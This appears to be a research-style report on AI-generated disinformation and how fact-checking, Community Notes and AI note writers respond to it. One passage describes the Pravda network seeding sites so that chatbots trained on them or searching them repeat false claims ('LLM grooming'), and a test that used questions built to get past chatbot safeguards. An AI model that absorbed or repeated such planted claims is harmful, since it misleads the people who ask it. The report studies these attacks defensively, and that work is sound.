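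Each accusation is a separate claim, so refuting one clears only one politician. A voter who learns that a candidate in Berlin has not murdered anyone has no reason to think better of the other 52 unless she also learns that the same campaign accused them all. In the earlier calculation about the water rumour, learning that five claims had one source lowered a resident's belief as much as four successful fact-checks. This supports CheckFirst's advice to avoid reporting on isolated fakes and always mention the campaign behind them, though CheckFirst's own reason is that reporting on a single fake can spread it further. Under the story model, mentioning the campaign would help less than in that calculation, because people tend to neglect the credibility of sources.

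Recognising the common source has helped the fact-checkers themselves. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* describes how Croatian fact-checkers at first took the emails for genuine requests, and how colleagues in Montenegro also lost time on them. They and others in the region then noticed that every message had the same excited wording and strings of links. They warned one another and now mostly ignore the emails.

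Clemson University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency suspect a link between Overload and the Social Design Agency, a company that runs influence campaigns for the Russian presidential administration. The company also runs Doppelgänger, which publishes fake articles under the names of real news outlets. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) quotes the line "our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens", which suggests that the operators care more about the overall account than about any one claim. The line is weak evidence that they succeed, because such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

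### A propaganda site before and after AI

Outsiders can rarely see what AI changed about a campaign, because few of them know when the operators began using it. DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet, is an exception. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that until 20 September 2023 the site copied every article nearly word for word from a few other sites. From that day the wording was new, and one article ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers compared the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

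| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the earlier period | 1 | 2.4 |
| Variety of topics (average entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The last four rows compare June with October on a language model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article fitted the description. Mentions of guns and crime rose even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked in October 2023. Because the site had cut its output in the two months before the change, the researchers calculated the 2.4-fold increase from its busier months earlier in the year. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people.

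The researchers tested whether the extra articles were less convincing by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Articles from both periods made readers agree more with the article's main point, and the difference between the periods was not significant. Readers also found the website equally credible in both periods. The operators therefore published more than twice as much without making each article less persuasive. The study doesn't show how many people read the extra articles.

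Most of these articles were real news stories, from Fox News for example, that the model had rewritten with a slant while keeping the facts, people and quotations. Some published articles still contained the model's notes, such as one describing the tone as cynical about the US government and NATO. The model also scored articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose what to publish. The operation used the site to launder more than a dozen wholly fictional stories. Members of the US Congress repeated one of these, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

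Checking the AI-written articles one by one would have achieved little, since many of the facts in them were accurate. The important finding was that the newspaper itself was fake. But after the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, its operators quickly set up several very similar ones.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than readers, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming". If a chatbot is trained on these sites, or finds them when it searches the web, it may repeat their claims to people who have never visited them.

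In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a rate of 5%. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used it to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned readers or linked the site to disinformation, but about a third presented its claims as one side of "conflicting reports".

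The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The later researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. In their own test, nearly all citations of Pravda sites came in response to very specific questions, some from NewsGuard and some the researchers wrote to match details found only on those sites. They concluded that the cause was usually a *data void*, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

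The finding is reassuring about well-known falsehoods, but less so about new ones. A new claim invented by a model is a data void until somebody checks it, because the only pages that mention it are the ones spreading it. The researchers acknowledge that people can create voids deliberately, in which case the difference between a void and grooming becomes small. A chatbot asked whether the city's water is safe might find the official test results, but if asked why the company dismissed a particular chemist, it might find only the rumour. A fact-check of that rumour would give the chatbot something else to cite, so it could be useful even if few people read it. The test was small, used only English questions, and took place on a single day with models that newer ones have since replaced.

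### True articles that support false narratives

A campaign can also use true material, which leaves fact-checkers with little to correct. Full Fact's annual report for 2026 says misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

The best measurement of this predates modern chatbots. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues studied links that a panel of 1.6 million American Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. They identified mainstream news articles that people who shared articles from fake news sites also tended to share, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets.

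One example is a 2022 *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, but people who shared anti-vaccine articles also shared it unusually often. Suppose that 800,000 people in a city of a million are vaccinated. If covid kills 10 in every 100,000 vaccinated people and 30 in every 100,000 unvaccinated people, 80 vaccinated and 60 unvaccinated people die. Vaccinated people account for 57% of the deaths, although their risk of dying was a third of that of unvaccinated people.

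To measure the pattern across many articles, the researchers used software that reduces a sentence to who did what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". They collected these phrases from fake news articles and from claims that fact-checkers had rated false, then searched for them in the mainstream articles. The mainstream articles that people shared alongside fake news contained 0.94 of these phrases on average, compared with 0.58 for the others. After adjusting for the politics of the people who shared them, the odds of containing at least one phrase were about 1.24 times as high for articles shared alongside fake news.

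The difference is modest, and the labels are crude. One label, "russian hack dnc", comes partly from articles denying that Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee, but an accurate news report that Russia did so would contain it too. Goel and colleagues accept that the labels are neither true nor false, and treat 0.58 as background noise. People may also share two articles simply because both interest them, not to support one with the other. But the researchers found tweets that used accurate headlines to argue against vaccines, and some people revived old reports of vaccine failures to make a point about new vaccines.

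Goel and colleagues also cite research on how misleading but strictly true content can reduce vaccination. In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied such content on Facebook, including vaccine-sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged. A platform that acts only on flagged falsehoods would miss these posts.

AI may make it easier to find and arrange true material that supports a false narrative. DC Weekly's operators were already using a model to choose and reframe real news in 2023. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate, though much less than when it could lie.

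### Finding narratives with software

Claim matching can't group different claims that support the same narrative, so researchers have built software that looks for narratives directly. Vistak and colleagues tested how well this works on Telegram. They collected about 1.35 million messages posted in 98 Russian- and Ukrainian-language channels between December 2024 and February 2026, then analysed the 81,369 that channels had forwarded or copied almost exactly.

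Three people labelled 412 messages by hand, using VoxCheck's list of pro-Russian narratives. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.89 on whether a message contained a narrative, 0.72 on which of nine broad themes it belonged to, and 0.63 on which of 32 narratives it supported. People who know the subject well therefore often disagree about which narrative a message supports.

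The researchers then tried several programs on a quarter of the hand-labelled messages. Those that looked for similar wording did badly, because a message often implies a narrative without stating it. For example, a post about one corrupt official in Kyiv may not resemble the sentence "Ukraine's authorities are discredited". Language models did better, especially after seeing a few worked examples. On all 412 messages, the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.82 for detecting whether a message contained a narrative and 0.76 for choosing the right theme.

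These scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged messages that really contain a narrative) and recall (the share of messages containing a narrative that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.82, the program would miss 18 of every 100 messages that contained a narrative, and 18 of every 100 messages it flagged would be mistakes. It flagged 29,649 messages in the full set, so roughly 5,300 of those would be wrong. That accuracy is good enough to track which themes are growing, but not to remove messages automatically. The researchers also give no score for how well the program chooses among the 32 narratives or the 380 specific claims beneath them, and a fact-checker would need that level of detail.

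The program is also limited by the list it compares messages with, which VoxCheck compiled in 2022 and 2023 and which contains 26 narratives and 360 claims. In 412 messages, the researchers found 20 new claims, which they grouped into six new narratives. Narratives change more slowly than claims, but someone still has to notice the new ones. The program doesn't judge truth either. It could flag an accurate report of corruption because propaganda uses the same theme, so Vistak and colleagues warn against using it without human oversight.

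In the study, only 121 of 34,967 forwarded messages passed between channels that mostly posted these narratives and the other channels. Messages copied without attribution passed between the two groups more often, in about 2% of cases. Most direct sharing therefore took place among channels that already posted similar material, which is one reason to doubt that producing more of it would change many minds.

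### Does volume matter?

The best-known skeptical paper is *Misinformation reloaded?*, in which Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that three fears about AI were overblown: that it would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, they doubted that better quality would make misinformation much more effective, because its producers often want their content to look simple or authentic. They also doubted that personalized messages would persuade most people, who pay little attention to them, and noted that AI had not improved the systems for delivering such messages.

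The effect of producing more falsehoods depends on demand and distribution. Falsehoods were plentiful before AI, and few people consumed many of them. Goel and colleagues cite one study in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources, and another in which over 90% of Facebook users shared nothing from such sources. If the additional falsehoods would reach only the same people, or nobody, they should change little. In the water calculation, a resident's belief depends only on the claims that reach her, not on how many were written.

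The evidence from elections mostly supports the sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the outsized effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In 2025, Russia tried hard to defeat Moldova's pro-Western government. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism counted over 450 pieces of content that Overload and other operations aimed at the country and its election. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged shortly before the vote that such operations were unlikely to have substantially shaped opinion. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's lost battle in Moldova* estimates that Russia spent about $150 million on the whole campaign and notes that it lost. The campaign may still have reduced the government's margin of victory.

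ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) reaches a similar view of that campaign, as its title indicates. But a campaign's reach can grow suddenly. Operation Overload's content first appeared on TikTok in May 2025, and videos from only 13 accounts received 3 million views before the platform acted.

One reply to the sceptics is that extra posts can make an opinion look popular, even if they may persuade few readers directly. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people who make political content with AI in India and people who defend against propaganda in Taiwan. The Taiwanese defenders saw deception as only one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain narratives seemed online. AI also helped propagandists work across languages and avoid detection. Even a fact-check that refutes every claim in the posts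 can't correct a false impression that most people in the city blame the water company.

Before AI, campaigns often posted one message from many accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls CopyPasta. The paper points out that a model can reword the message each time while the campaign still benefits from the effect of repetition on belief.

AI agents could weaken the argument about distribution. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, discusses "swarms" of agents that could spread disinformation. Agents that run accounts, reply to people and promote one another's posts would supply some of the distribution that text alone lacks. They could also hold conversations, which persuaded people more than a short message did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The 2023 debate over personalised messages did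 not cover that effect. But agents would still need real people to notice them and reply.

In September 2026, two months before the US midterm elections, Lautman (2026) reported in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that researchers had found 16 fake videos in a few weeks. The operators had altered the voices of celebrities, including Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd, so that they seemed to tell people not to vote for Democrats, and had added CNN's logo. Fact-checkers could answer 16 videos one by one, but the videos may all leave the same impression, that famous people have turned against the Democrats. Counting the videos doesn't show whether they changed any votes. To find that out, researchers would need to know who saw them and how those people would otherwise have voted.

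## Fact-checking as it operates: coverage, speed and reach

Fact-checkers could probably answer the 16 fake videos about the US midterms within a week. A rumour spread across a thousand posts is harder to answer, and the effect of checking then depends on how many of the posts are checked, how soon, and how many people see the checks. Meta and X have changed how they correct posts since the start of 2025, and AI programs now write many of the corrections on X, so researchers have been able to measure some of this on live platforms.

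### How much people can check

For December 2025, 38 organisations reported 1,605 fact-checks to EDMO, an average of about 42 each. At that rate, between one and two a day, an average organisation would take nearly four days to check the five claims in the water rumour if it checked nothing else.

Duke University's Reporters' Lab has counted fact-checking projects worldwide since 2014. Its latest count found 437 active projects on 1 June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*), more than twice as many as at the end of 2016 but fewer than the 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The *Washington Post* ended its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts in Ireland closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

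If each of the 437 projects published 42 checks a month, the monthly total would be about 18,000. The true total is probably lower, because EDMO's network includes large news agencies such as AFP and dpa. Of the 141 organisations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees.

Meta supplied much of fact-checking organisations' money by paying them to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States and let users write Community Notes instead. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, Meta supplied 34.3% of the average organisation's revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before. Over a third of organisations cut staff, and 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. The share that checked claims about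 climate science fell from 75% to 56%.

Meta's *How fact checking works* still promises independent fact-checkers outside the United States. Meta renewed many of their contracts to the end of 2026, often for much less money, according to *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*, from Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. In September 2026, Meta announced that it would take Community Notes to 16 Latin American countries. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta also suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end.

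### The steps of an automated check

Software can do some of the work of fact-checking. An automated check has five steps: finding a claim worth checking, matching it against earlier checks, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and publishing it.

The Community Writer, a program that proposes Community Notes on X, covers most of these steps. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how it performed over four weeks in June 2026. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. The program receives lists of posts that users have doubted. The largest list takes in a post after a single sign of doubt, such as a reply asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. This is what happened to the posts on that list:

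| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the list | 682,889 |
| Passed a filter that predicts whether a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a draft that passed the quality checks and went to human raters | 8,981 |
| Carried a visible note in the end | 946 |

The filter looks at a post's content, audience and author, and keeps raters from spending time on notes that few people would see. It also removes some good candidates, cutting the share of posts with a displayed human-written note that the list included from 73% to 56%. Many posts on the list were accurate or had tiny audiences, so the drop from 682,889 to 946 doesn't measure how many falsehoods the program missed.

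The Community Writer researches each post separately, which claim matching would avoid. Choi (2026), in *Angry but Accurate*, looked for tweets from 2020 and 2021 that repeated any of 15,374 false claims about covid, most of them from fact-checkers. A search program picked the 100 tweets closest in wording to each claim, and a language model classified each tweet as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. The model was right 83% of the time on a test set.

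The search found 195,922 tweets that supported a false claim, about 13 per claim. Popular claims probably had many more, since the search stopped at 100. It also found 68,815 tweets that opposed one of the claims, a quarter of all matches. A system that relied only on similar wording would have put warnings on many tweets arguing against the falsehood. Because the search depended on shared words, it would also have missed rewordings that had none in common with the original.

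Matching helps only when a claim rewords one that has already been checked, and it is not always clear whether a claim is a rewording or new. In *MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025), a small language model rewrote claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact over three rounds, in the voice of a Democrat, a Republican or a moderate. The claims moved further from the originals with each round. Programs that sort claims into true, half true and false did much worse on the rewritten versions, with F1 scores up to 49.7% lower.

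That figure is probably too pessimistic for current systems. The programs were small or older models, and they had to judge each rewritten claim using the evidence PolitiFact had gathered for the original. If a rewrite had become a different claim, that evidence might not have settled it. A small model also decided which rewritten claims were true, so some of the apparent errors may have been correct answers.

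Evidence is easiest to retrieve when the answer is already online. The Community Writer searches the web and X. For posts with pictures or video, it compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of any source it might cite, because a note that says a video comes from another country needs a source with the same video. Such a program could find the water company's published test results, but it couldn't ring the laboratory.

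Accuracy on fresh claims is hard to measure because professional fact-checkers disagree with one another. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a test in which three fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked chatbots about. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure the model did about as well as a professional, but a program could hardly score much higher when the fact-checkers disagree so often. The test also used an older model than Grok 4.20, which the Community Writer was using by June 2026.

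Wack and Warren compared Grok's verdicts with those of another AI system, Perplexity, on a sample of posts from January and February 2026. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with Grok on 84% of the posts Grok called true and 80% of those Grok called false. Agreement between the two systems doesn't show that either is right, since both may rely on the same web pages.

### Engagement after Facebook's labels

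The best evidence on how professional fact-checks work in the field comes from France. For 18 months from December 2021, a researcher worked as a fact-checker at AFP and recorded 944 false stories that the team considered at its daily meetings. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) compared changes in Facebook circulation between the stories the team checked and those it did not, and estimated that a fact-check reduced a story's circulation by about 8%.

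According to Indicator, AFP did not fact-check some stories because it lacked time and others because it couldn't find definitive evidence. The comparison depends on the checked and unchecked stories being similar, but stories without clear evidence may spread differently from those a checker can refute. The 8% also combines several causes. Facebook put a prominent label on posts that fact-checkers rated false and showed them to fewer people, and users deleted more than twice as many posts from the checked stories.

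The whole effect came from stories that AFP rated "False". Stories with milder ratings kept circulating as before, which suggests that fact-checking may do little to slow narratives built from accurate facts.

An earlier experiment, reported in Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev's *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (2022), found a much larger effect. The researchers showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign. People who also saw a fact-check, or could choose to see one, shared the statements about 45% less. The two results would agree if the fact-checks in the field had reached only about 18% of potential sharers before they decided whether to share, since 45% of 18% is about 8%. One difference is that fact-checks on Facebook, unlike those in the experiment, were often unavailable when people made that decision, though the studies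 differ in other ways too.

It is less certain whether people who have been corrected become more careful. Cagé and colleagues found that Facebook users whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later. On X, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares accounts in the four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts and finds no such change. Facebook could also limit a post's audience after a fact-check, so its users may have had more reason to change.

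### Which posts get a Community Note, and when

Raters on X mark each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains how the software checks that people who usually disagree both like a note. It predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

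The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings on the platform. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the viewpoint term can account for their ratings and the note's helpfulness stays low. If raters on both sides like it, viewpoint explains little of their ratings, so its helpfulness rises. A note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and must pass several other tests.

The software also pulls each note's helpfulness towards zero, which has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. If k people have rated the note, and r is their average rating after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, then:

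helpfulness = r × k / (k + 9)

A note with 9 ratings therefore needs an average of 0.80 to reach 0.40. With 30 ratings it needs 0.52, and with 90 it needs 0.44. The rule makes it harder for a few friends to get a note shown, but good notes on less popular posts often fail to reach the threshold. Laprevotte examined 529,847 hidden notes that had passed every other test, and a third needed only more ratings of the same quality to reach the threshold. Among those at least six months old, 69% had received no ratings from established raters after the third day.

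X shows about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Notes on health posts took a median of 10.4 hours to write and another 7.2 hours to rate, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), and 88% never received enough ratings for a decision. Professional checks have been slower still. Laprevotte cites a median of four days from a false narrative's first appearance to a fact-check during the 2022 US midterms.

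Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced spread by 62% and doubled the odds that users would delete the posts. But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place. If a note cuts reposts by 46% over the remaining 20%, it prevents about 9% of the total, which is close to the estimate for Facebook's fact-checks.

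Most misleading posts never get a visible note. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Seven months later, only 968 (3.3%) carried a visible note. Grok had judged many of the posts true, and those needed no correction. But even if all 968 were among the roughly 9,300 posts that Grok judged false, only about one in ten of those would have had a note.

Notes do appear more often on posts that more people see. The 3.3% of posts with a visible note received 5.3% of the likes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites research in which accurate notes were less likely to appear on polarising subjects such as national elections, because raters from opposing sides had to agree on them. This is a serious weakness against political narratives, which often polarise people.

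Meta's Community Notes cover less of what fact-checkers choose to check than X's do. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) looked at posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025, and found notes on 20.5% of those on X and 3.0% of those on Instagram. Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about fraud in the New York mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many US posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme, and that its notes system is newer than X's and needs time. Meta could be labelling more posts overall while missing most of the Instagram posts AFP debunked, since users may write many notes on subjects that fact-checkers leave alone.

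### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began to let AI programs propose notes, which people still rate. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026 one of these programs, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the visible ones. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had no note from a person, so the program was covering posts that people had passed over. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time.

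The number of notes that X shows each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI writers probably caused much of the increase, but not necessarily all of it. In late 2025, X also introduced a second scoring system that can approve notes with fewer ratings, according to Laprevotte, and this would have increased the number even without AI.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, independently tested AI-written notes on X. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their program wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among partisans, especially on the right, but on average raters of every leaning found the AI notes more helpful. They also tended to say the AI notes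 were less biased and cited better sources.

Yet X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. X let AI programs see a post only after enough users had reported it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. The AI notes collected a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, a difference that matters a lot under the formula above. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did better than the human ones.

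The program did best on health and conspiracy theories, where there are established sources to cite. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Invented images and videos may have no original for a program to find, so faster research would help least with these posts.

More notes also mean more work for the volunteers who rate them. The Community Writer deletes notes that seem likely to fail, and its notes took only 22% of all ratings but made up over half of the visible notes. Laprevotte suggests instead changing the approval rule so that X would show a note if its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X had already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule added 35,945 notes, which raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule approved.

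The new rule would have approved only three-quarters of the notes that X showed, and those would have appeared a median of less than an hour earlier. A looser rule may also be easier to abuse. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could already keep helpful notes from appearing.

### Asking a chatbot in public

Many people on X reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get an answer within seconds. Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. That is nearly 200,000 a month, more than ten times the 18,000 checks that all the world's fact-checking projects might produce in that time. Many requests concern the same post, though, and some are jokes at the poster's expense.

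Chatbots check a different mix of claims from professional fact-checkers. Among the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true, whereas "True" and "Mostly True" make up 11% of PolitiFact's ratings and 29% of those on Snopes. X shows Community Notes only on posts that raters consider misleading, so nobody outside the programme saw the 2,981 notes in which contributors vouched for posts in the sample. For example, a resident who doubts a genuine notice to boil water can get confirmation from Grok but not from a Community Note.

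Nearly 90% of the questions were about whether a claim was true, and 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. A chatbot's verdict on a claim may be enough even if the picture beside it is a deepfake, but a fake can also mislead people who never think to ask about it.

Grok answers quickly but often without clear sources. Only 30% of its answers named or linked to a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest cited nothing. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 169,137 exchanges in which Grok's replies often had small audiences, whereas a note appears directly under the post for everyone. Chatbots and notes mostly deal with different posts, so they rarely correct the same falsehood. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap among 69,157 posts that users had asked about.

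In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content before and after it published articles on that material. Several gave misinformation both times. A published check therefore doesn't reliably reach people who ask a chatbot instead of visiting the fact-checker's website.

### How the losses multiply

A simple calculation shows why a correction that works well on its readers can have so little effect overall. Suppose that every item supporting the water rumour has the same audience. The share of the rumour's effect that checking removes is then roughly:

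effect removed = share of items checked × share of views still to come × share of viewers who see the check × share of belief it removes

The numbers in this table are invented. The middle columns show checking by hand and checking with a great deal of automation.

| Share | By hand | Automated | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that get a check | 0.1 | 0.8 | A lot for rewordings, much less for new claims |
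| Views still to come | 0.3 | 0.7 | Drafts come sooner, but people take hours to rate them |
| Viewers who see the check | 0.5 | 0.5 | Very little, because platforms decide where checks appear |
| Belief that the check removes | 0.5 | 0.5 | Perhaps something, if a reply answers the reader's own reasons |
| **Effect removed** | **0.75%** | **14%** | |

The automated system reduces the effect about 19 times as much, but still leaves 86% of it. Even if it checked every item the moment it appeared, it would remove only 25%, because half the viewers would miss the check and the other half would keep half their belief. Better software for finding and matching claims could not raise the 25%. Showing the check to every viewer would double the reduction, but only the platform can do that, and Meta withdrew its fact-check labels in the United States.

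Real figures for X give a result similar to the one in the manual column. Notes appeared on 20.5% of the posts that AFP had debunked. If 20% of the engagement was still to come when a note appeared, and the note cut later reposts by 46%, notes prevented about 2% of all reposts of those posts. This assumes that everyone who saw a post also saw its note. The engagement figure predates AI note writers, so the current result may be better.

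The formula underestimates the effect of fact-checking in one respect because it counts views. A resident may see forty posts about lead in the water, and one good check could lower her belief in the claim no matter how many of those posts were unlabeled. In another respect, the formula overestimates the effect because it treats the drop in belief as permanent, although some corrections wear off within weeks.

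Matching improves both coverage and timing, which the table doesn't show. A platform that has already refuted the claim about lead can label a new rewording as soon as someone posts it, before anyone else has seen it. Automated checking can therefore keep up with a model that only rewords old claims, as long as the platform shows the labels.

New claims undo much of this. Suppose the automated system has covered 80% of the thousand posts about the water, and someone then uses a model to write another thousand posts that spread five new claims nobody has checked. The share of posts checked falls from 80% to 40%, and the effect removed falls from 14% to 7%. To get back to 14%, checkers need evidence on all five new claims while people are still reading the posts.

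## Trials that compare methods or act on the source

Warnings about manipulation techniques and action against accounts don't require checking each new claim, so they might work better than fact-checks when AI keeps producing new claims for one narrative. Comparing separate experiments can't show whether they do, because the experiments used different falsehoods, questions and countries. Some researchers have tested several methods on the same material, but very few have tested action against the source.

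### Warning or correction

Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, ran an experiment for the European Commission's research centre with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each person read a mock online newspaper article that made one of six false claims about climate change or covid vaccines, such as that the world has not warmed since 1998. Some people first read a warning about strategies that misleading articles use. Others read a correction afterwards, which explained the strategies and refuted the claim. Some of the warnings and corrections named the Commission as their source, and others named no source.

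The table shows how much each version reduced the share of people who would pass the article on to express agreement with it, compared with people who saw neither a warning nor a correction.

| Response | Source named | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | None | 9.2 |
| Correction | European Commission | 7.1 |
| Warning | None | 5.8 |
| Warning | European Commission | 4.4 |

All four versions also roughly halved the odds that people strongly agreed with the claim. Corrections did slightly better than warnings on agreement and sharing, but no better on how credible people found the article.

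This small advantage may come from content rather than timing, since only the correction dealt with the claim in the article. The trial also didn't test the main advantage of a warning, because nobody read a second article that used the same strategies. People answered the questions straight away, so the results don't show which response has the longer-lasting effect. They suggest that a checker who already has a refutation should use it, and that general warnings are more useful for claims nobody has identified.

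Reviews of attempts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories disagree about how well fact-checking works. Scientific American's *Conspiracy Theories Can Be Undermined with These Strategies, New Analysis Shows* describes a review which found that fact-checking and counterarguments largely failed, while warning people in advance was more promising. A newer meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, pooled experiments with 27,996 people and found a small average effect of 0.16 on a scale similar to d. Its estimates suggest that fact-checking specific claims and fitting the content to a person's beliefs can raise the effect above 0.3. This fits the results of the AI conversations, which did both. But the meta-analysis rates 82% of the studies as at high risk of bias, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

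A much larger trial, *Combating misinformation*, tested nine responses in the same setting on 33,233 Americans. The responses included debunking, inoculation, digital literacy tips and reminders to think about accuracy. Many helped people distinguish true headlines from false or misleading ones, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share. If several methods work on readers, cost and reach may matter more to a platform than finding the best one. But the participants judged headlines, so the trial doesn't show whether any of the responses would weaken a narrative built from many claims.

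### Effects on belief in true information

In autumn 2022, researchers compared fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, with about 2,000 people in each place. They tested a common form of each response and a revised form meant to avoid side effects. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated two false and three true statements on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). These are the changes in the American ratings, compared with a control group:

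| What people saw | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips on spotting partisan bias | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| News adding that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

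Fact-checks worked best, and only they improved the Americans' ability to tell true statements from false ones. In Poland, fact-checks lowered belief in the false statements, but no response clearly improved this ability, and ordinary news about misinformation made it worse. In Hong Kong, no response had a significant effect. The revised versions were not reliably better than the common ones.

The fact-check that stressed who made the claim lowered belief in the false statements about three times as much as in the true ones. If it had the same effect on everything people read, anyone who read more than about three true statements for each false one would lose more true belief than false belief. But the harm may not last, because both the benefits and the added doubt had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again after a week. Most of the responses left trust in journalists,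 scientists and other institutions unchanged.

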